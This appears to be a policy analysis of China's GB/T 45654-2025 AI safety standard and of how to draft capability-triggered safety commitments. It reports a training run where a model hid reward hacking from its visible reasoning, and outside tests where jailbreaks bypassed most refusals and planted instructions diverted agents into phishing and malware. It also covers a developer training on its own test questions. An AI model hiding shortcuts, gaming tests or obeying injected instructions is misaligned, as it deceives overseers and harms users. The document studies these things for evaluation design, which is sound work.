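Some of the testing became simpler. TC260-003 required three separate checks of the model's answers, by hand, with keywords and with a classification model, each on at least 1,000 questions. The 2025 standard combines the keyword and classification-model checks into one automated check, but it expands other requirements. Assessors used to draw 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, and now draw that many from each type of data. The question banks must now cover every language and type of output. Providers must also check their models regularly for backdoors,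 which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and there are new rules for models that run on a user's own device.

The 2025 standard omits several requirements that were in TC260-003, the 2024 document. A provider that built its service on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model, had to choose one already on file with the regulator. Providers also had to assess the supply chain for their chips and software. They had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers can now set these limits themselves. TC260-003 also included a general instruction to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that could deceive people or help to create biological weapons.

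A common complaint about checklists is that they penalise anyone who finds a better method. Under TC260-003, a provider whose measures differed from the document had to mark the provision as "does not conform", but could then explain its approach and prove that it was equally safe. The 2025 standard has no such procedure. It leaves room for other methods by putting most of the numbers in a reference appendix, but it no longer has a clause specifying what proof a provider should offer.

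The authorities issued the standard in April 2025, on the same day as two related standards, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). Providers can use these when they need more detail about training data or labelling.

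GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't appear to have been revised in 2026. A commercial catalogue page, *GB/T 45654-2025 PDF English*, still listed it as valid in March. Drafting has moved to related subjects, and in January TC260 published a draft of general guidance on the security of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026).

A more important project is a standard of basic security requirements for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on the standard and gave the drafters 18 months. This standard will be mandatory, so its force will not depend on the filing system. The following month, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reported that standard-setters had also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with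 each other and with outside tools.

### What speaks for fixed tests

The main advantage for a provider is knowing what to do. The small company in the example doesn't need a theory of how AI could cause harm, or a team to develop one. It can read the standard, hire people to write 3,000 questions and work out what the assessment will cost. Judging the main test and both refusal tests by hand means reading at least 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, one person could finish in about seven working days. Parts of the standard are still vague, such as the duty to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but a company can plan most of the work in advance.

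Fixed tests also let an assessor check a reported score, say 94 percent, by drawing another 1,000 questions from the same bank, putting them to the same model and counting again. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether the company's own risk analysis was reasonable, which would take more expertise and leave more room for argument. Counts may still differ, because two assessors may disagree about whether an answer harms the national image or discriminates by region. The company's written criteria should reduce such disagreements, but each company writes its own criteria and questions, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

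Without the limit on refusals, the easiest way to pass would be to train the model to refuse anything sensitive. A model that refused every question would be useless, but it would do very well on the main test because a refusal contains no defamation or incitement. It would also score 100 percent on the questions it should refuse. Under the Chinese appendix it would fail, because it would refuse all 300 ordinary questions and the limit is 15. A company can make this test easier by writing bland questions, but the questions still have to cover China's political system and history.

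## What a passed test shows and what it leaves out

Under GB/T 45654-2025, a model passes the main test if at least 900 of its answers to 1,000 random questions are acceptable. The result only estimates the share of acceptable answers the model would give to the whole question bank, so a model whose true share is slightly below 90% can pass by luck, and one slightly above 90% can fail.

### How precisely the test measures an average

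Suppose a model's true rate is 88 percent. In a sample of 1,000 questions, it will give 880 acceptable answers on average. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10 answers. To pass, the model must score about two standard deviations above its average, which happens about 3 times in 100. A model with a true rate of exactly 90 percent passes about half the time, and one at 92 percent almost always passes.

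The appendix calls for two such checks, one by hand and one by software, and the model has to pass both. The table below assumes that the assessor draws a separate sample for each check, that the bank is large, and that neither check produces grading errors.

| Model's true rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88 percent | 3 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
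| 89 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 53 percent | 28 percent |
| 91 percent | 88 percent | 77 percent |
| 92 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent |

Chance affects the result even less when the question bank is the smallest permitted, because the 1,000 sampled questions are then half of the 2,000 available. A model that can answer 88 percent of the bank correctly would pass a single check only about 4 times in 1,000. The test therefore measures an average well, and a drafter would gain little from a larger sample.

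Mistakes in judging the answers can matter more than luck. If the human assessors overlook one bad answer in five, a model with a true rate of 88 percent will appear to have a rate of 90.4 percent. It will then pass the manual check about two-thirds of the time instead of 3 percent of the time. The company writes the criteria, and lenient ones would have the same effect.

A model that only just passes, with a rate of 90 percent, would presumably give harmful answers much less than one time in ten in everyday use. The question bank concentrates on risky subjects, whereas people also ask chatbots about recipes and homework.

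### How whole categories can fail

The 90 percent pass mark applies to all 31 types of risk together. Suppose a company builds a bank of 2,000 questions, with 50 each on promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and health-based discrimination. Its model gives unacceptable answers to all 150 of these questions and acceptable answers to the rest, for an overall rate of 92.5 percent. An assessor who sampled 1,000 questions would find about 75 unacceptable answers, all on those three subjects, and the model would almost certainly pass.

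Some of the less prominent risks have a minimum of only 20 questions each, so a model can fail more of them. If it failed all 20 questions on each of nine such risks, it would get 180 questions wrong and score 91 percent. Those nine could include all five commercial violations, defamation and loss of privacy.

A larger bank can hide even more failures, because the minimum for each type of risk is a number of questions, not a share of the bank. In a bank of 10,000, a company could include just 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern core values or discrimination. Those 850 questions would make up 8.5 percent of the bank, so a model that failed every one of them would still score 91.5 percent if it answered everything else well. An official would probably object to such a lopsided bank, but it would meet the appendix's numerical minimums.

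The separate test of questions that the model should refuse makes up for some of this. It has a stricter threshold of 95 percent, and its bank covers the same 17 risks. If a bank of 500 had 20 questions on each of two risks, a model that answered all 40 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 92 percent and would almost certainly fail. A model that answered only the 20 questions on one of those risks would have a rate of 96 percent and would usually pass.

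The refusal test cannot detect a model that gives a prejudiced answer to an ordinary question, such as which of two job applicants to hire. The model should answer that question, so it doesn't belong in the bank of questions to refuse. That bank also doesn't have to cover the other 14 risks.

### Training to the test

A provider builds the question banks on which its own model will be tested, and it can also train the model on test questions. The Standardization Administration of China suggests that providers make a model's output safer during training by setting up a "safety risk test question bank", using it to optimise the model, and then testing the model again.

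The training bank may or may not be the bank that the assessor uses. The two have different names and definitions. The appendix calls the assessment bank the "generated content test question bank", which has to cover every type of risk, language and kind of output. The training bank consists of questions that can make the particular model produce risky output. A careful provider would keep the banks separate, but neither the clause on training nor the appendix's instructions for building the assessment bank forbids using the same questions in both.

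The omission is odd because the standard requires separation elsewhere. People who label data are not allowed to review their own work, and providers must keep the computing environment where they train a model separate from the one where it serves users.

Overlap between the banks could easily make a failing model pass. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of questions it has never seen and to every question it was trained on. It would score 90 percent on the assessment bank if half the bank was in its training data, and 100 percent if the whole bank was. A second assessor who drew another 1,000 questions from the same bank would confirm the result, although the model would still fail one in five new questions on the same subjects.

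Monthly updates to the question bank reduce the problem if the provider writes enough new questions and tests the model on them before using them in training. Training on test questions can also be useful, because a model that has practised on 2,000 varied questions about discrimination may learn to avoid discrimination in general. But we can't tell from its score on those same questions whether it has learned this or memorised the answers.

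Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers an analogy. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. Over the run, the frequency of words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

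The passage, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model had improved.

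Google's run illustrates how training against a measurement can improve the score without improving the behaviour it was meant to measure. The analogy is limited because Google's run involved written reasoning, while the Chinese test concerns final answers. The run isn't evidence that any Chinese provider's model behaves this way.

A result can also depend heavily on who chooses the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the capabilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek selected and reported, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them not public, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). It scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, one point behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6,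 but 44 percent on a private software test on which Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions, so the difference doesn't mean DeepSeek invented its results. The difference doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions either, since the tests measure different skills. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which DeepSeek may not have done.

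### Rare failures and deliberate attacks

A model with a perfect score may still fail on rare occasions. If it fails 0.3 percent of the time, its chance of passing 1,000 independent questions in a row is 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. Statisticians usually use 5 percent as the cutoff for ruling out an explanation, so zero failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

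A failure rate of 0.3% is acceptable for many kinds of content. A service that answered a million similar questions a day would produce about 3,000 bad answers, but most would be things like careless generalisations about a region. The same rate would be far too high for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million answers, an assessor would need about three million answers without a failure.

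Random sampling is also a poor way to find failures that someone can cause on purpose. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its refusal training. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) gives an extreme example. It reports the newest test of a leading Chinese model, carried out for the research organisation FAR.AI on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 percent under a simple attack on its safeguards. A model that complied at the lower rate would answer about one of the 300 questions that the Chinese appendix expects it to refuse, well within the 15 that the appendix allows.

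The standard addresses attacks by requiring providers to monitor what users type, to prevent malicious inputs, and to have procedures for emergencies. The assessor checks these duties by reading the provider's documents and logs. The appendix doesn't instruct the assessor to attack the model and record how often the attack succeeds. A company could include jailbreaks in its question bank, but the minimum requirements for the bank don't include them.

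Outside tests of Chinese models have repeatedly found weak resistance to attack. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. It also found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

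These results predate the national standard, which took effect that November, although TC260's similar requirements were already more than a year old. DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, did no better. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could bypass its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. One publicly available attack on the previous model still worked without changes.

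CAISI isn't neutral, since the US government wants American companies to lead, and the announcement of its 2025 results included the commerce secretary's declaration that American AI "dominates". But FAR.AI's later results support the same conclusion. Such weaknesses aren't confined to China, either. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found some way around the protections of every system it has tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although some companies' protections are better than others'.

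The Chinese test may still have scored these models correctly. CAISI and FAR.AI measured whether attackers could get harmful help, and a model can do badly on that and still answer 95 percent of ordinary test questions acceptably. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a good answer. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A Chinese assessor checking for content that harms the national image might have passed some of the same answers.

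### Filed services and downloadable weights

Several of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. The service that a provider files with the Chinese regulator also includes safeguards. Under the standard, the provider screens users' inputs with keywords and classification models, suspends users who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employs staff to monitor the output. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented, so its results apply to the downloadable model and not necessarily to DeepSeek's service in China.

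The difference matters less for the qualified rate than for the rest of the standard, because the qualified rate already measures output before any filtering. If a company publishes the same weights it tested, the 90 percent result applies to them too. But the company may publish a different version, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run copies on private systems where nobody can monitor them. Once the weights are public, the developer can never withdraw the model.

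The test works best for a service that stays under the provider's control, because the provider can repeat the assessment after an important update and the regulator knows whom to ask for the records. If someone downloads the model and retrains it to answer every request, the original score no longer describes the model people are using.

### Abilities that no category covers

All 31 types of risk describe content or the harm it does to someone, and none describes what a model is able to do. An assessor might classify working instructions for a weapon as content that endangers national security or people's health, or put them under a catch-all item for anything else the law prohibits. But the question bank doesn't have to include any questions about weapons, and a model that refused such a question would pass it even if it was capable of answering.

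For example, in July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

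The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Chinese test couldn't produce a finding like this because its assessors put individual questions to a model and never give it a network to attack. A low score on harmful content therefore wouldn't show how far the model could get into a network.

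Moonshot itself considered the ability important enough to limit. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, and it planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A few weeks later, FAR.AI found that the model readily gave harmful help under attack. The two reports are compatible because FAR.AI measured how often the model complied, and a model can comply with a request to help with a cyberattack without being very good at it. Moonshot's decision also shows that a Chinese developer may go beyond the checklist, although its score on the 31 risks would not have indicated that it should.

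### What a better test could repair

The Chinese test has a good defence against much of this criticism. Its drafters wanted to reduce harms that appear often in a chatbot's output, and an average is a sensible measure of those. It would be unreasonable to reject a test of everyday content because it cannot also detect whether a model can attack a computer network.

Separate pass marks for each type of risk would solve most of the pooling problem, but the drafter would have to set them carefully. Suppose the assessor draws 50 questions for each of the 31 types, or 1,550 in all, and requires 90 percent in every type. A good model with a true rate of 92 percent in each type would pass all 31 less than once in 1,000 tries, because a low score by chance in any one type would fail it. If the minimum were 80 percent, the same model would pass about 95 percent of the time. A model that failed every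 question in one type would still always fail the test, and one with a true rate of 70 percent in one type would fail at least nine times in ten.

This change would not require a larger bank. Raising every minimum to 50 questions would bring their total to 1,550, below the existing requirement of 2,000. The assessor could keep the 90 percent threshold for the overall average, so that a model couldn't pass by scoring 80 percent everywhere.

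Hidden questions would do most to prevent training to the test. The regulator or an outside body could keep its own bank of questions, use part of it in each assessment, and replace any that became known. Providers would still know the 31 risks and could train their models to avoid them, but they couldn't practise on the exact questions. But somebody other than the provider would have to write and update thousands of questions, in every language and type of output. Providers would also find it harder to predict their results and to challenge questions they considered unfair.

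Larger samples help rule out rarer failures, but only slowly. If a software check of 30,000 answers found no failures, and the software made no mistakes, it could show that failures occur less than about once in 10,000 answers. Deliberate attacks require a different kind of test, in which skilled people search for weaknesses and the assessor records what they find and how long it takes. The result depends on their skill and the time they have, so it is harder to set a fixed pass mark.

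None of these fixes would make the test measure dangerous abilities. Even with secret questions about biological weapons and a pass mark of 100 percent, a model that knew the answers but refused to give them would pass, and so would one that knew nothing. The assessor would need a capability evaluation to tell them apart.

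## How to write a capability-triggered commitment

A capability evaluation obliges a developer to act only if someone has decided beforehand which result matters and what the developer must do about it. The drafter of an if-then commitment describes how a harm would come about, works out which capability it requires, and sets the level of that capability at which the duty begins. The drafter then has to choose tests, leave a safety margin, specify safeguards, and decide what happens if they aren't ready.

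The condition matters because strong safeguards can be difficult to implement as well as costly. In 2024, when Karnofsky made the case for if-then commitments, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse almost everything else.

The commitment can be useful before any model meets its condition. Test designers know what to look for, and a developer that expects the ability in two years can start preparing now. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's report that its security and misuse teams had to greatly speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level.

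### From a threat to an ability

Karnofsky's main example is a model that replaces an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may have time, money and basic equipment but lack the experience to notice and correct mistakes. A model that could talk such people through the work would greatly increase the number who could cause a catastrophe. The dangerous ability is therefore interactive coaching, which is much harder than reciting facts about pathogens.

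This account of the threat could be wrong. Novices may fail because they lack manual skill, which no adviser can supply by chat. Karnofsky suggests checking with an experiment in which a human expert stands in for a future model. One group of participants can message the expert while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and a control group cannot. If the expert's advice makes little difference, a model's advice probably won't either, and the drafter should look for another threat. If the advice helps, the transcripts will show where people got stuck, and testers can put the same questions to a model.

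Only some threats justify an if-then commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. The AI capability behind the threat should also be one that could emerge fairly soon. He leaves out threats that society could contain after the first incidents. If a model made fraud easier, for instance, banks could improve their fraud detection before the losses grew too large. OpenAI similarly tracks only harms that are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy.

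Karnofsky also requires that the safeguards be hard to put in place. If a protection is quick and easy to adopt, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, so there is little point in building a system of thresholds and tests around it. A drafter can put easy protections in a checklist and reserve capability-triggered commitments for hard ones.

### How much ability is too much

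The drafter now has to choose a level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

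A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. It also makes it harder for a company that has a model to sell to persuade itself that the risk was acceptable all along. But it depends on risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably for AI, and it gives companies an incentive to underestimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should accept.

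Some invented numbers show how this could work for the biological example. Suppose a regulator will accept one additional successful attack per century, or 0.01 a year, and ten people or groups make a serious attempt each year. Each attempt can then have at most a one in 1,000 chance of success. OpenAI's biological tests divide the creation of a weapon into five stages, from ideation to release. If a novice has the same chance, *p*, of passing each stage, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is *p*⁵, which equals 0.001 when *p* is about 0.25.

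A model would then reach the capability threshold when its help lets novices complete a typical stage 25 percent of the time. If their success rate without the model is 10 percent per stage, their chance of completing all five stages is one in 100,000, which adds little to the total. With 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 16 percent.

Real stages aren't equally hard, and nobody knows how many people would try. But the calculation requires the drafter to state assumptions that others can dispute. Someone who thinks a capable model would lead many more people to try can raise that number and recalculate.

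Koessler and colleagues give a smaller role to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is a poor guide to danger, but developers can measure and forecast it early, so it can help identify which models need closer testing.

### The same threshold in three frameworks

Companies usually describe their biological thresholds in words. OpenAI's threshold for novices appears in its Preparedness Framework and, almost unchanged, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares OpenAI's wording with that of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, and with that of Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold, as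 Karnofsky quotes it.

| | OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A non-expert |
| How much it helps | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly" | "Significantly" |
| Compared with what | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Not stated | "Other means" |
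| What they can then do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it | Develop a known biological threat |

A model could cross one of the three thresholds without crossing another, even though they sound alike. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but not help release it would meet OpenAI's description but might not meet Anthropic's.

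The choice of comparison matters more as time passes. "Other means" could include rival AI models, so a new model might provide no significant extra help because several dangerous ones were already available. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids this problem, since the tools of 2021 will not improve. But that comparison becomes harder to test, because a control group would have to work without tools they now use every day.

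None of the companies defines "meaningful" or "significant" with a number, but a threshold can be more exact without one. Anthropic's separate threshold for new kinds of weapon describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The test is whether a model could replace a world-class specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two assessors could still disagree about a particular model, but they would have the same team in mind.

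### Tests that give early warning

The most direct practical test for the biological example would be a laboratory trial in which novices used the model to attempt a harmless task as hard as making a weapon. Karnofsky calls this kind of test a "limit eval", meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year and use for a decision. If the novices succeeded, the model might still be unable to cause a catastrophe in the real world. But no harder practical test would remain, so he argues that the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

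Limit evals like this are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on easier question tests. An easier test gives useful warning if any model that could pass the limit eval would also pass it. Once models do well on the easier test, the developer needs a harder one. A commitment should therefore specify at least two tests and make the second compulsory when the first no longer rules out the ability.

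OpenAI's framework has this structure. The company sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model reaches these scores, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group doesn't have to ask for one, though, and a firmer commitment would give it less discretion.

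*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the company's newer tests, which also go beyond factual questions. One asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments, and another asks it to invent new methods in computational biology. In the third, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests may be better evidence of whether a model could help an expert create something new than of whether it could help a novice make something known, so a drafter still has to match each test to its threshold.

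To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools. If it plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker would. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. Testers can also overestimate a model that has memorised similar problems, so they try to keep test questions off the public internet.

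A commitment that requires "a controlled trial" should also set a minimum size, because trials that are too small could produce falsely reassuring results for years. Suppose novices complete a harmless version of one stage 10 percent of the time without the model and 20 percent of the time with it. With 30 people in each group, a standard statistical test would detect this doubling only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take roughly 200 people in each group.

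### The safety margin and the time between tests

A safety margin has to allow for error in the test and for growth in the model's abilities before the next test. In the worked example, the capability threshold is 25 percent. If 37 of 200 novices complete the stage with the model's help, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate goes up to about 24.5 percent, so the developer can rule out the threshold. With 38, the interval reaches 25 percent, so a developer that had to act whenever it couldn't rule out the threshold would act once the measured rate reached 19 percent.

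With only 30 novices, the same rule would require action after three successes. We would expect three novices to succeed without any help from the model, so even a useless model would trigger the safeguards more than half the time. A larger trial would be worth its cost if the safeguards were expensive enough.

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind when it strengthened its biological protections in 2025. The rule gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because better tests let it postpone costly safeguards until they are needed. The developer's staff still have to judge what counts as ruling out a capability.

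The margin for growth depends on how fast models improve. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the trend continues, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6), which is about 3.2 over six months and 1.8 over three.

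Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. A developer that tests every six months has to act at about 31 hours. If it set a higher threshold, a model could fall just below it at one test, and a successor could pass 100 hours before the next. If the safeguards take three months to prepare and the developer doesn't want to stop work in the meantime, the threshold has to be lower still.

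| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Action level if safeguards are ready | Action level if safeguards take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82 hours | 46 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56 hours | 31 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 10 hours | 6 hours |

Yearly testing would force the developer to act at a tenth of the dangerous level or less. Many models that posed no threat would then need full safeguards, and the commitment would lose much of its advantage over a rule that applies to everyone. With frequent tests, the developer can set the trigger closer to the dangerous level without being reckless.

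Time horizon is only a stand-in for a dangerous ability. METR measures it largely on software tasks, and the ability to coach novices in a laboratory may grow faster, slower or in jumps. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, with no clear step up. A drafter would do better to run the same biological test on several generations of models and use the growth rate from those results. Without such results, 3.6 months is a reasonable starting assumption, but a permanent rule shouldn't rely on it.

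The developer should test each substantially new model before release, as well as on a fixed schedule, because a single new model can bring a large jump in capability. Preferably, it should do so before its own staff use the model widely. The tests take time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. For comparison, AINews reported that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports every three to six months. Those reports cover much more than test results, but on METR's trend, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 from one report to the next.

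### Matching safeguards to the ability

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as the success rate of novices who use it. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level, and the developer should be able to explain why the remaining risk is then acceptable.

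We can calculate such pairs of capability level and required safeguards from the invented numbers for the biological example. With ten attempts a year and five stages per attempt, a model that gets novices through each stage 40 percent of the time would lead to about one successful attack every ten years. The regulator accepts only one a century, so the safeguards would have to stop about nine attempts in ten.

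| Success rate per stage with the model | Successful attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.01 | None |
| 40 percent | 0.10 | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.78 | 98.7 percent |
| 80 percent | 3.3 | 99.7 percent |

A commitment with one threshold and one fixed standard of protection requires the same safeguards for the 40 percent model and the 80 percent model. Those safeguards may be enough when a model first crosses the threshold and much too weak a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this by adding a second, higher biological threshold.

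A developer may be able to stop 99.7 percent of attempts even though attackers often get past a model's refusals. Getting one forbidden answer is far from completing a weapon, and the developer can combine refusals with monitoring and, as OpenAI's framework suggests, limits on who can use the model. If refusals stopped 80 percent of attempts and monitoring caught 90 percent of the rest, together they would stop 98 percent. They will stop fewer if the people who are good at jailbreaks are also good at evading monitoring.

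Weight security needs its own indicator, since a thief could run the model without any monitoring. Karnofsky's sample commitment requires that determined users reliably fail to get weapons advice from the model and, separately, that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of testing ability and safeguards side by side. The testers had one version without biological safeguards, one with the outer filters switched off, and others with the full protections that customers would get. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full protections had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

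Some safeguards already have measurable targets. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Anthropic plans to keep its filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced, which gives outsiders a minimum to compare them against.

OpenAI's general standard for safeguards is much looser. The company must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but the framework doesn't set those levels. The "High" standard requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" and says nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

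### When the safeguards are not ready

A commitment has to specify which activity must wait for each safeguard. At its threshold for novices, OpenAI calls for security controls first and misuse protections only before release. This order makes sense because a thief can steal a model before its release, but the public can't jailbreak it until then.

Under Karnofsky's stricter version, a developer that can't meet the requirements should neither deploy nor store a model with the dangerous ability. Because the developer can't create such a model without storing it, it would probably have to pause development when tests showed that the ability was near. A wider safety margin could therefore also mean an earlier pause.

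The wording of this clause can make a pause optional. In its 2024 framework, Google promised that if a model reached the warning level too early, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. More precise tests may be a sensible response, but the word "or" let the company choose them instead of a pause. A drafter who wants both should write "and", and set a deadline for completing the new tests.

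Developers also want an exception for when competitors are less careful. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

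A company can also delay a release without such a clause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, the company had rewritten its policy, and GovAI had described the change from its original promise to pause. A written clause has the advantage that others can know beforehand when a delay is due and object if it doesn't happen.

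### How vague wording empties the form

Stelling and colleagues, all then at SaferAI, tried to measure how much existing frameworks commit companies to do. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

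The scores are low partly because a score of 100 would require practices that may not yet exist for AI. A more useful comparison is with a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing practice of any company on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Even this combined framework would get only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the weakest of the four areas. That area includes how much risk a company will accept, its risk and control indicators, and the levels at which each applies, which are the parts that turn an if-then commitment into a definite promise. All the companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

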